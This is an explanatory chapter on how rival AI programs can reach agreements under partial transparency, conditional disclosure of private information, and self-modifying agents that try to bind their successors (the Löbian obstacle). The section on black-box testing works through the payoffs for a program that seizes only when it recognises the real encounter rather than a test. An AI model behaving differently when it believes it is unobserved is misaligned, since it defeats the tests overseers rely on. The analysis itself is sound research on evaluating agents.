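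## How much can rivals agree to when they see only part of each other?

Few rivals will show each other their complete code. A company may let a competitor send questions to its program without revealing the code, or two rivals may know only that they use software from the same developer. Duclaux and colleagues call this *partial transparency*, meaning that each program receives incomplete evidence about the other's code. Their model ranges from the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where the programs learn nothing about each other, to the program game, where they learn everything.

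### Acting on a belief about the rival's code

Both players in the model choose a program from the same known list. Each program then receives a *belief* about which program the rival chose, with a probability for every program on the list. The belief depends only on the rival's actual choice. Under full transparency, it assigns that choice a probability of 1. With no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the rival chooses.

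DupocBot, which shares only if it can prove that its rival will share, needs a small change to work with a belief. For each program the belief allows, the new version searches for a proof that the program would share with it. It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and shares if the total reaches a fixed *caution level*. Suppose the belief assigns a probability of 0.5 to a copy of the same program, 0.3 to a program that always shares and 0.2 to one that always seizes. The total is 0.8, so the new version shares at a caution level of 0.8 but seizes at 0.9.

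A rival can exploit this version of DupocBot, though not the original. If the rival in the example is the program that always seizes, the agent shares anyway and gets −1. The agent's proofs are correct, but they are about programs that the rival might have submitted and didn't. They also show only what each program would do if it were certain whom it faced. The actual rival also acts on a belief about whom it faces, so a program that would share with a known partner may seize because its evidence is vague.

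### Changes that the rival cannot detect

Sharing becomes impossible if each player can change what its program does without changing what the rival sees. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, the list contains another program that gives the rival the same belief and takes that action.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that nobody chooses at random.) In the sharing game, the only such outcome is mutual seizure. The main part of the proof has four steps.

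1. Take any program equilibrium, and suppose the agent's action is not its best reply to the rival's action.
2. The agent can then submit a different program that takes the best reply and gives the rival the same belief.
3. The rival's program receives the same input as before, so it takes the same action as before.
4. The agent therefore gains by switching, which is impossible in an equilibrium. So the agent's action must already be a best reply, and the same argument applies to the rival.

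For the converse, suppose each player in a Nash equilibrium submits a program that always takes its equilibrium action. Neither program responds to the other, so a player who switches programs can change only its own action, and it cannot gain by doing so in a Nash equilibrium.

The four steps use only one player's undetectable deviations at a time, so one secretive player is enough to prevent sharing. Suppose B can deviate undetectably and A cannot. B must then seize in any pure equilibrium. A would get −1 by sharing with B and at least 0 by seizing, so A seizes too. B therefore gets 0, when it might have had 2 if A could detect its deviations.

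Rivals can escape the theorem without revealing everything, however. Deviations are undetectable only if every program on the list has a lookalike that acts differently. If the evidence identifies even one program with certainty, a player that submits it cannot secretly replace it. That program could then work like CliqueBot by sharing only when it sees the belief that its own code produces, even if the evidence left every other program on the list uncertain.

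### Tests that a program might recognise

Black-box testing, which shows a rival only how a program responds to trial inputs, can easily leave some deviations undetectable. According to Duclaux and colleagues, such tests can deter betrayal only if the program cannot distinguish the real encounter from a test.

Partial success at telling them apart may be enough for a cheat. Suppose a rival runs *n* tests and shares only if the program shares in all of them. A cheating program seizes whenever it thinks the encounter is real. It recognises the real encounter with probability *r*, and mistakes any given test for the real thing with probability *f*. Its owner expects

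3(1 − *f*)ⁿ − (1 − *r*),

while the owner of a program that always shares gets 2. If the cheating program never mistakes a test for the real encounter, *f* is 0 and the owner expects 2 + *r*. Cheating then pays however rarely the program recognises the real encounter, and extra tests are useless.

Occasional mistakes by the program change this. With *r* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.05, the cheat's expected payoff falls from 2.35 against one test to about 1.94 against four, which is less than an honest owner gets. If the program always recognises the real encounter, the rival must catch it at least one time in three to deter cheating. This is the earlier condition on *d* − *e* for a rival that never wrongly rejects a sharer. Running more tests helps only if they are realistic enough that the program sometimes mistakes them for the real encounter.

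### How much transparency did sharing need?

Duclaux and colleagues measured the effect of partial transparency in a computer experiment with the same eight programs and payoffs as in their study of full transparency. One program always shares, one always seizes, two are called DupocBot and CupodBot, and the other four decide by running the rival's code against other programs. One of those four, for example, shares if the rival would share with a program that always shares. Each of the eight had a version that acts on a belief and a caution level.

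The beliefs came from two kinds of signal. Behavioural signals gave more probability to programs that treat more of the eight opponents the same way the true rival does. Code signals gave more probability to programs whose code is structured more like the true rival's.

To compare the two, Duclaux and colleagues defined transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the rival's identity that a signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, identifying the rival takes three bits, or three well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A signal with a transparency of 0.48 removes an average of 1.44 of those bits, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely programs.

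They varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and calculated every equilibrium at each step. The table gives the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full sharing existed.

| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Code signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, mutual seizure was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but full sharing became possible at 0.48 and stayed possible at every higher level. More cautious programs needed more transparency. At a caution level of 1 they needed full transparency, because any weaker signal leaves some probability that the rival is the program that always seizes.

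Rivals with low caution levels needed less transparency when they compared code than when they compared behaviour. The reverse was true at caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9.

Mutual seizure remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency. But when Duclaux and colleagues repeated their population simulations, every population at or above the threshold reached full sharing. No population below it did, and most ended in mutual seizure. In three narrow ranges of low transparency, populations with behavioural signals cycled among four programs without settling, and both sides shared only about a fifth of the time.

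The thresholds depend on which eight programs were on the list. The true rival was always one of them, and none was designed to look like DupocBot and then seize. Duclaux and colleagues tried other lists, but only under full transparency. A rival that can write any program would probably look for one that produces a reassuring signal, so 0.48 is not an estimate of how much real rivals must reveal.

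The results also depend on the unsolved problem about proof length, which determines what happens when DupocBot meets two of the other programs. The table assumes that DupocBot finds no proof in either case. Under the opposite assumption, full sharing still occurs at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, as transparency rises from low levels, sharing becomes possible, then impossible, then possible again. More evidence would therefore not always help. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more evidence helps in general, since a clearer signal makes betrayal easier to detect but also changes how every program behaves.

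The programs' decision rule also limits sharing. At any transparency above 0, each of the eight programs produces a distinct belief, so a program that knew how the signals were made could identify its exact rival from the belief. Undetectable deviations are therefore absent from almost the whole experiment. Yet below the thresholds the programs usually cannot sustain any sharing, because they only add up probabilities and compare the total with a caution level. Better use of the same evidence might let rivals share at much lower transparency.

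### Seeing only a similarity score

Rivals may be able to share even if all they learn about each other is a single number. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study agents that see only a noisy score of how differently the two make the decision at hand. Each player submits a threshold, and its agent shares if the score is at or below that threshold. Each agent's score is the gap between the two thresholds plus separately drawn random noise, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

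If both players submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, the score never exceeds 1, and both agents always share. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 1 − *x*, with *x* no more than one half. The gap becomes *x*. The player's own agent now shares with probability 1 − 2*x*, because its threshold has fallen and the score has risen. The rival's agent shares with probability 1 − *x*. The player who switched expects

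3(1 − *x*) − (1 − 2*x*) = 2 − *x*,

which is less than the 2 it had before. A larger cut does worse still, and so does raising the threshold, because that also makes the two agents less alike. So neither player gains by switching.

In a donation game with cost *c* and benefit *b*, the same calculation gives *b* − *c* − (*b* − 2*c*)*x*, so sharing is stable only if the benefit is at least twice the cost. It is stable in the sharing game, where the benefit is three times the cost, but not with a cost of 2.7 and a benefit of 3. FairBot could sustain sharing in both cases, so the more limited evidence restricts what the rivals can agree to.

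The amount of this noise makes no difference. If it ranged from 0 to 100, both players could submit a threshold of 100. Lowering one threshold would then change both agents' behaviour a hundred times less, but the player who lowered it would still lose more than it gained. The shape of the noise does matter. If it follows a bell curve and the benefit is exactly twice the cost, the results of Oesterheld and colleagues imply that each agent shares at most half the time in equilibrium.

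They also prove a folk theorem. For any outcome that gives both players at least their threat points, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The measure can be as simple as a score of 0 if both players submitted the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. But someone must inspect both policies and report the score honestly, so the rivals have to trust that examiner even though they no longer have to examine each other.

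Similarity has an advantage over full inspection in that it can favor equal deals. When programs can read all of each other's code, very unequal deals can be equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under some natural conditions on the similarity measure, the best similarity-based equilibrium in symmetric games like the sharing game is unique and gives both players the same payoff. Two policies that treat each other differently can't be very similar. The idea offers less guidance for rivals with unequal strength or different options, since it is unclear what being similar would mean for them.

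The researchers also trained neural networks to play such games. When randomly initialised networks took turns learning the best response to each other, they generally ended in mutual defection. Networks that were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random networks found partly cooperative equilibria. Self-interested learners may therefore fail to find a workable equilibrium on their own, even when one exists.

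### Visible code and hidden strength

In the sharing game, a rival that can read an agent's final code does not need to know the goals or strength of the agent's owner, because the code alone determines whether the agent shares. Hidden facts matter again when the two sides must agree on how much each gets. As in the earlier bargaining examples, one side may then fight because it cannot convince the other of its strength.

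Suppose A and B dispute a resource of size 1, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A strong B wins with probability 0.7 and a weak B with probability 0.3, so a strong B expects 0.6 from a fight and a weak B expects 0.2. A thinks there is a one-in-five chance that B is strong. If A offers B 0.6, either type accepts and A keeps 0.4. If A offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, so A expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. A therefore makes the low offer, accepting what it thinks is a one-in-five risk of a fight.

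B could let A's inspectors in to see how strong it is. But DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a case where the inspectors would also discover a weak point in B's defences. To add numbers to their example, suppose the weak point is in one of two places. If A attacks the right place, A gains 0.1 and B loses 0.3. If A attacks the wrong one, A loses 0.2. A would lose 0.05 on average by guessing, so it would attack only if an inspection had shown it the right place.

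| What happens when B is strong | B gets | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| B reveals nothing and fights | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B admits inspectors, takes 0.6, and A attacks the weak point | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A offers 0.7 after an inspection and is bound not to attack | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A strong B would therefore rather fight than admit inspectors, even though they would report its strength truthfully. B faces this choice because it cannot prove its strength and settle the dispute without also exposing the weak point that A could exploit.

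DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. B submits a program that reveals B's strength and weak point only if A's program is bound to offer 0.7 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one, and never to attack. B's program can check this before it reveals anything. A also does better, getting 0.8 from a weak B and 0.3 from a strong one, or 0.7 on average, compared with 0.68 before.

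Neither side gains by submitting a different program. If A's program lacks the required limits, B's program reveals nothing and A is back to 0.68. If a strong B refuses to disclose, A's program offers only 0.2, and B can get at most 0.6 by fighting.

### What conditional disclosure can achieve

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version of this result. Each player has a *type*, meaning the private facts about it, and all players start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is. Each player submits a device that determines what the player does and discloses, and both can depend on the other players' devices. Each player can reveal its exact type or nothing, and anything it reveals is certain to be true. The players can also coordinate using a shared random signal.

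Under these assumptions, the players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each type at least as much as it could guarantee itself if the others punished it while hiding their types from it. This includes every efficient outcome that meets this minimum. An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. Each device reveals its owner's type to players with the agreed devices and carries out the agreed plan. If one player submits a different device, the other devices reveal nothing to that player and punish it.

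Keeping the punishers' types secret is important, because a player who knew them could often defend itself better. A device that revealed everything unconditionally would remove this secrecy. In a related model by Peters and Szentes (2012), the devices disclose unconditionally, so they can support fewer outcomes.

Devices that recognise only the agreed devices have CliqueBot's weakness, so DiGiovanni and Clifton built a more flexible program based on Oesterheld's simulating program. It checks whether the other programs would disclose their types and follow the plan, and cooperates if they would. Like Oesterheld's program, it has a small probability *e* of cooperating without completing this check.

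The drawback is that a rival can exploit the program by deviating. Its gain is at most [1/(1 − *e*)² − 1] times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2 per cent of that payoff when *e* is 0.01 and 23 per cent when *e* is 0.1.

Showing code to a rival before deciding whether to show it anything else also poses a practical problem, because the code may contain the private information. B's program might store the location of the weak point in plain text, so A would learn it by checking B's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy in a separate module that B can show without revealing the rest of its program.

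They also suggest placing copies of both agents in a sealed computing environment. The copies could read each other completely but report only the actions and disclosures they had chosen. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete everything inside it. Both sides would have to trust the environment, but it would make no decisions about the deal.

DiGiovanni and Clifton present all this as an ideal standard, and say that neither existing institutions nor AI systems are transparent enough to meet it. Developers who work separately might also produce commitments that the other side's program can't interpret. B's program would then find no proof that A had bound itself, and a strong B would fight even though A was willing to accept the limits.

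### When silence reveals a type

If B can prove its strength and chooses not to, A may reasonably infer that B is weak. Suppose B could be any of many types, from weak to strong, and A offers a better deal the stronger it believes B to be. The strongest type gains by proving its strength, because otherwise A would treat it as average. Once the strongest type does so, A lowers its estimate of a silent B. The next strongest type then gains by disclosing too, and so on down, until only the weakest type has no reason to disclose.

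Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Where it holds, A only needs to know that B could have offered an inspection, not have the power to demand one.

The argument fails because disclosure makes the strongest type worse off by exposing the weak point. A then learns little from silence, since both strong and weak types have a reason to keep inspectors out. A should consider what else an inspection would expose before treating a refusal as a sign of weakness.

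Disclosure may also bring no reward. Suppose there is no weak point, but A always offers B the smallest amount that B would accept. A strong B that proves its strength gets 0.6, the same as it could get by fighting. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines cases like this, where a party that learns the other's type leaves it with no more than its outside option. Many patterns of disclosure can then be equilibria. A could encourage disclosure by committing to give a proven strong B more than the minimum, such as the 0.7 in the earlier deal.

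Even that can lead to fighting if some strong types cannot prove their strength. Suppose A now thinks that B is strong with probability 0.75. If B cannot disclose anything, A does best by offering 0.6 to everyone, and nobody fights. But suppose A offers 0.7 to any B that proves it is strong, and four in five strong types can do so. B then proves its strength 60 per cent of the time. When B is silent, the chance that it is strong is 0.15/0.4, or 37.5 per cent, and A does better by offering 0.2. A strong B without proof refuses this offer and fights.

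Allowing disclosure has raised the risk of war from zero to 15 per cent and lowered B's expected payoff, averaged over its possible types, from 0.6 to 0.56. *From Design to Disclosure* similarly warns that the ability to disclose evidence can leave a party worse off in some equilibria. A rival that knows some honest agents lack proof should infer less from silence, but in this example the correct inference still leads to war.

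Unravelling can also stop because the other side has too few actions to choose from. A might adjust its offer for every small difference in B's strength, but a player in the sharing game can only share or seize. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) study choices of this kind in *Withholding Verifiable Information*. In one of their examples, a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the seller profits only if the buyer takes a bundle, which she does when she expects quality of at least 0.75. A seller whose product has quality of 0.5 or more can choose to prove only that it is at least 0.5. The average quality of these products is 0.75, so the buyer takes the bundle from all such sellers.

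The same thing can happen in the two-step game with a sharing cost of 2.7 and a benefit of 3, where First should share only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that Second will reciprocate. Suppose Second's reliability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and Second can prove facts about it. All types with a reliability of 0.8 or more could prove "at least 0.8" and nothing more. Their average reliability is 0.9, so First is just willing to share, although it would refuse those below 0.9 if it knew their exact reliability.

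First gains nothing on average from these deals. If every type revealed its exact reliability, First would share only with those above 0.9 and would gain 0.15 per deal on average. It can try to get this result by assuming the lowest reliability that any vague proof allows. Shishkin and colleagues show that full disclosure is also an equilibrium in games like theirs, so the outcome depends heavily on how sceptical each side expects the other to be.

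### When nobody can verify the disclosure

Conditional disclosure works only if A can check what B reveals. Otherwise, a weak B would claim to be strong to get 0.7 instead of 0.2.

Françoise Forges proved a corresponding folk theorem in 2013 for players who can make conditional commitments but cannot verify each other's types. As DiGiovanni and Clifton explain, her equilibria must also be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no type can gain by claiming to be another. This condition can rule out every efficient deal.

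In the example with a one in five chance that B is strong, A would rather fight than accept any deal that always keeps the peace. If the two sides never fight, both types of B must receive the same share on average, because otherwise the type with less would claim to be the other. A strong B needs at least 0.6, so a weak B must also get at least 0.6, which leaves A with at most 0.4. If B fought whatever A offered, A would still expect 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.52.

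The two sides could make lying less attractive by fighting some of the time. Suppose a B that admits weakness gets 0.3, while one that claims strength gets 0.7 with probability *π* and otherwise fights. A weak B that lies expects 0.7*π* + 0.2(1 − *π*), which is no more than 0.3 only if *π* is at most one fifth. To keep weak types honest, A would have to fight at least four in five of those that claim strength, including the ones telling the truth. Fearon's costly signals work in a similar way.

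Whether conditional disclosure can prevent a fight may therefore depend on which fact is in dispute. Inspectors can count B's weapons, but B's willingness to bear losses is harder to examine. If B is a program, its code might specify how much it values the resource, or its goals might be spread across millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. In that case, A could know that B would disclose its goals honestly if it could, but still be unable to tell whether B is determined or bluffing.

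## Can an agent make promises for its successor?

In every deal so far, the agent that made the promise also had to keep it. During a longer deal, a firm may appoint new managers, and a program may rewrite its own code or build a better program to take over. A promise to share then lasts only if each *successor*, meaning whatever later acts in the agent's place, keeps it too. The promise can therefore fail even when power is steady, whereas in the two-period model it failed because power was shifting.

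An agent that means to keep its word will want successors that also keep it, but it usually builds a successor to do things that it can't. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares point out in *Vingean Reflection* (2015) that an agent able to predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to rely on general facts about how the successor chooses, rather than work out what it would do in every situation. Fallenstein and Soares call this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

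### An agent that acts only on proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the act serves its goal. An earlier design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), rewrites its own code only on the basis of an internal proof, as *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes. Agents *tile* if they can approve successors like themselves, which can do the same in turn, and so on, as identical tiles cover a floor.

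Let the agent's goal be to keep a deal, and call an act *safe* if it keeps the deal. Building a successor is an act, and it is safe only if everything the successor does is safe. Suppose the successor follows the same rule as its parent and uses the same system *T*. The parent reasons as follows, with □ again meaning "*T* can prove".

1. From the successor's code, the parent proves that the successor takes an act *b* only if □(*b* is safe).
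2. To approve the successor, the parent needs to prove that if the successor takes *b*, then *b* is safe.
3. It could get from the first statement to the second if *T* proved □(*b* is safe) → (*b* is safe) for every act *b*.
4. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this conditional for an act only if it also proves that the act is safe.
5. So *T* would have to prove that every act is safe, including seizing the whole resource. But *T* also proves that seizing breaks the deal, so *T* would be inconsistent.

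A consistent *T* therefore can't prove the third step, so the parent refuses to build the successor. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. The parent can't avoid it by proving that the successor will never find a proof that seizing is safe. As in PrudentBot's case, that proof would require the system to prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

The result is strange because the parent would act on a proof that some act was safe if it found the proof itself, yet it can't approve in advance of another agent acting on the same proofs. It can still approve successors simple enough to predict, such as a program that always shares, but it has the least reason to want those.

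### Trusting only weaker systems

A formal system can prove that a weaker system is trustworthy. Let *T*₀ be Peano Arithmetic, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₃ can approve a successor that uses *T*₂, because it can conclude that anything the successor proves is true.

But each handover uses up a level. An agent that starts at *T*₁₀₀ can have a hundred generations of such successors, and the last of them, at *T*₀, can't approve any more. Starting at an infinite level doesn't remove the limit, because an agent whose system justifies trust in every *T*ₙ still has to choose a particular *T*ₙ for its successor, and the levels run down from there. There are larger infinite levels, but every descending series of them also ends after finitely many steps.

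The successors also get worse at mathematics, so an agent that hoped to improve itself would build successors that could prove less than it could. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that keeps growing new ones. *T*₁ can prove that every strategy beats every hydra, but Peano Arithmetic can prove this only for one given height of hydra at a time.

A rival could read the level from the agent's code and count the handovers left. The deal needn't collapse when they run out, since the last generation can keep it. But to do so, that generation could never replace itself with anything it couldn't predict, and its rival might keep improving in the meantime.

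### Slepnev's two questions

Vladimir Slepnev, who first showed that two FairBots share, reduced the problem to a toy model in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. Someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. A program is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor that those accept, and so on. Any other program is a loser. In the bargain, saying yes to chocolate stands for keeping the deal. The programs can look up whether Peano Arithmetic proves any given statement, so computing time is not an issue.

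Three simple programs always say yes to chocolate but differ in which successors they accept. The first accepts none, so it wins but can never improve. The second accepts only exact copies of itself, so, like CliqueBot, it rejects equivalent programs that are written differently. The third accepts any program that Peano Arithmetic proves to be a winner. It wins but rejects itself, because accepting itself would require a proof in Peano Arithmetic that every provable winner is a winner. By Löb's theorem, such a proof would make even a program that refuses chocolate a provable winner, which is absurd.

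Löb's theorem had made cooperation between FairBots possible, so Slepnev tried a similar approach here. Let program X accept Y if Peano Arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X accepts itself, but it also accepts every other program. Suppose the statement is provable for some Y. Then X accepts Y, and since a winner accepts only winners, if X is a winner, so is Y. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. This holds for any Y, so X accepts even programs that refuse chocolate, which makes X a loser.

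Slepnev solved this by counting the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. X now accepts Y if Peano Arithmetic proves that, for every *n*, if X can't lose within *n* steps, then Y can't either.

X can't lose in one step, because it always says yes. If Peano Arithmetic proves only truths, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. Then its successors can't lose in two, so X can't lose in three, and so on for any number of steps. X accepts itself, many variants of itself, and every program that Peano Arithmetic proves to be a winner.

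The circular argument that ruined the earlier rule no longer works. If X accepts Y, it follows only that Y lasts at least as long as X, minus one step. This is one step short of the statement X needs, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

A line of successors that starts with X can improve in many ways, but it can't choose heirs by searching for proofs in a stronger system that assumes Peano Arithmetic proves only truths. X rejects a program that does this, even if the program is otherwise identical to X. The argument above can be carried out in the stronger system, so that system can prove that X is a winner. If Peano Arithmetic proved that the new program can't lose sooner than X, the stronger system could also prove that the new program is a winner. It could then prove that the new program never accepts a refuser, which implies that the stronger system is consistent. But no consistent system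 of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Other ways to keep the proofs

*Parametric polymorphism*, an idea of Fallenstein's that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe, also counts steps. It adds to *T* a symbol *k* for an unspecified whole number, and agents try to prove that an act keeps the deal for *k* more steps. Under a new axiom, if *k* is above 0 and the system proves a statement about *k*, the same statement is true of *k* − 1. So if a successor proves that its act keeps the deal for *k* steps, the parent can conclude that the act keeps it for *k* − 1. Adding the one step it takes to build the successor gives the parent the *k* steps it needs.

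The new system is consistent. If *k* is 0, the axiom is trivially true, and if the system is true for one value of *k*, it is also true for the next. From outside, we can therefore take *k* to be as large as we like. The agent itself only gets a guarantee for some unknown number of steps, and only if that number has not reached 0. It isn't clear what it would mean for a rational agent to believe in such a number.

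Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe an endless series of systems in which each trusts the next, so that no generation is weaker than its parent. If the trust were unconditional, each system could prove itself trustworthy, which would make it inconsistent. So the axiom of trust at level *n* applies only if *n* is not the code number of a proof that standard set theory contradicts itself. Each system can check any particular *n*, but can't prove that every *n* passes. The construction is consistent, but the first system in the series proves that set theory contradicts itself. A rival might reasonably worry about an agent that believed this.

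James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) returns to Slepnev's model and changes what the agent has to prove about a successor. A program is *good* if it says yes to chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good in this same sense. Payor's agent says yes to chocolate and accepts exactly the programs it can prove good. To accept itself, it must prove that any successor it can prove good is provably good, which is trivial, so the agent tiles.

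The agent has shown only that a proof will exist at each handover. Concluding that every successor really says yes still requires assuming that the proofs are correct. The agent also rejects some harmless successors, such as a program that accepts an heir after proving that a proof of its goodness exists. Payor himself calls the method brittle and doubts it would adapt to less tidy settings. The method does avoid one problem of exact copying. Because the definition of "good" refers to itself, two designers might construct it differently, but by Löb's theorem all the versions are provably equivalent, so agents built on them accept one another.

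### Why Löb's theorem helps two FairBots and hinders a parent

FairBot needs "if it is provable, then it is true" to hold for only one statement, "both programs share." The programs' code makes this true, because each program shares if it finds the proof. Duclaux and colleagues call such a statement potentially self-fulfilling.

Proving that an act keeps the deal doesn't cause the act to keep it. No code therefore establishes for the parent that if *T* proves an act keeps the deal, the act does keep it. The parent would have to infer this from general confidence in *T*, and would need it to hold for every act the successor might consider, including the bad ones. Löb's theorem would then give a proof that the bad acts keep the deal too, so a consistent system can't have that confidence.

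Even if we are quite sure that Peano Arithmetic proves only truths, that doesn't help the parent. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses, the theorem's condition concerns what the system can prove about itself, not what we believe about it from outside. A rival, unlike the parent, is outside the system.

### Could the rival check the successor instead?

A rival that uses the same formal system as the agent faces the same limit. Suppose the agent follows Slepnev's step-counting rule, and a FairBot searches Peano Arithmetic for a proof that every successor will keep the deal. It won't find one, because such a proof would show that the agent never accepts a program that refuses, and hence that there are statements Peano Arithmetic can't prove. Peano Arithmetic would then have proved its own consistency. FairBot therefore seizes the resources, even though every successor would have kept the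 deal.

A rival that assumes Peano Arithmetic proves only truths can follow Slepnev's argument for itself. It needs this assumption only once, and the conclusion covers every generation. So the rival may be able to prove that the agent and its successors are trustworthy even when the agent cannot.

The problem returns if each side vouches for everything the other might prove. Suppose A's system proves that B's system is sound, and B's system proves that A's is consistent. A's system can verify that B's proof exists and already treats B's proofs as true, so it would prove its own consistency. Both sides could avoid this by using Peano Arithmetic to approve successors and a stronger system to check each other. That works if how each line of successors acts doesn't depend on what its stronger system proves about the other line. If both sides promise to share only with a line they have checked,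 the checks depend on each other again.

Rice's theorem sets a separate limit. No general method can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in some specified way. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites both limits in discussing systems that improve themselves. If the rival lets the agent appoint any successor, it may be unable to tell whether that successor will keep the deal. It could instead require a proof, in an agreed proof system, that a successor will keep the deal before it takes over. Checking such a proof is mechanical, even if finding it was hard. This requirement would rule out some successors that would keep the deal but can't be proven to, and the agent might accept that to keep the rival's cooperation.

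### Trust without proof

Few real agents prove anything before they act. People rely on their own future judgement with no guarantee that it is sound, and organisations choose new leaders who they think will probably do well. In the two-step sharing game, First only needs to believe that Second is more than one-third likely to keep its word. The Löbian obstacle may therefore seem to result from an absurdly high standard. Fallenstein and Soares agreed that real agents were unlikely to base everything on formal proofs, but used proofs because they had no better formal model of an agent trusting a successor that it couldn't predict.

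But small doubts add up over many handovers. Suppose First must make an irrevocable concession now and benefits only if every later generation keeps the deal. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing the commitment on intact, the chance that it survives a hundred handovers is about 37 per cent. After 110 handovers the chance is below one third, so First should refuse. A program that revises itself often could go through 110 versions quickly.

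A reader of Payor's post suggested letting the permitted error shrink with each generation. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent at the first handover, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth at the third and so on, the chance that the promise never fails stays above 98 per cent. Later generations would have to be far more reliable judges of their successors than the first. Payor replied that someone must also explain why anyone should trust the probabilities.

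Probabilities remove the logical obstacle. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The most developed example of such reasoning is the *logical inductor*, from *Logical Induction* (2016) by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. This algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. The probabilities act like market prices, and no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking a limited amount.

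A logical inductor comes to trust its future self. Its current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability being above 0.9, is at least about 0.9. A consistent proof system can't trust its own proofs in this way for every statement. The inductor avoids paradox by remaining slightly uncertain about its exact probabilities. For example, its probability for the sentence "the inductor's probability for this sentence is below one half" approaches one half, but the inductor never becomes sure whether that probability is below one half.

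This self-trust has two gaps as a basis for a promise. First, it holds only in the long run. Demski and colleagues note that the inductor's beliefs can be almost anything at the start, and a rival that has to decide today can't tell from the theorem whether they have settled down yet. Second, the theorem concerns what the future self will believe, not what it will do. In the two-step game, the later self knew it had promised to share and seized the resources anyway.

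### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues therefore studied choices as well as beliefs. They define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. Rivals will rarely trust each other in this sense. In the sharing game, either side would turn the other into a program that always shares, if it could, and then take 3. A deal needs only the weaker expectation that the other side will share if it is supposed to.

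Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which already recommends paying the driver after the ride. They prove that one version, which picks its entire policy at the outset, never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, so long as its results depend only on its outward behaviour. For any policy with self-modification, some policy without it produces the same behaviour and so does equally well. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one huge computation never has to trust anybody.

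The other version decides one act at a time, and it can have good reason to modify itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and won't remember the first when it reaches the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one too. It would do better to rewire itself to always press green.

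Their main theorem assumes that no such traps exist, that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation, and that the agent knows which decision rule it will follow later. The proof compares what happens if the agent modifies itself now with what happens if it doesn't.

1. Forcing a later act is worth as much as only pretending to modify itself, in a case where it would have taken that later act anyway.
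2. This is worth no more than the best pair of acts it could choose, one now and one later, without any modification now.
3. The agent expects its later self to choose the second act of that pair, and expects to do at least as well as if it had named the act itself.
4. So modifying itself is never better than the best act that leaves it as it is.

The agent doesn't need to predict its later acts, so the theorem is consistent with Fallenstein and Soares's point about smarter successors. But the third step requires the agent to judge the value of a later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call their results sketches and the limits on self-modification severe.

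The theorem has two further limits that matter for the bargain. It shows that the agent gains nothing by changing itself, but the agent may still change when it is indifferent. It also assumes that rewards depend only on the agent's behaviour, not on the code that produces it. A rival that reads code may break this assumption. An agent facing CliqueBot, for example, could gain by rewriting its own code to match CliqueBot's. FairBot does not require matching code, but it may find a proof that one program cooperates and fail to find one for an equivalent program with more tangled code.

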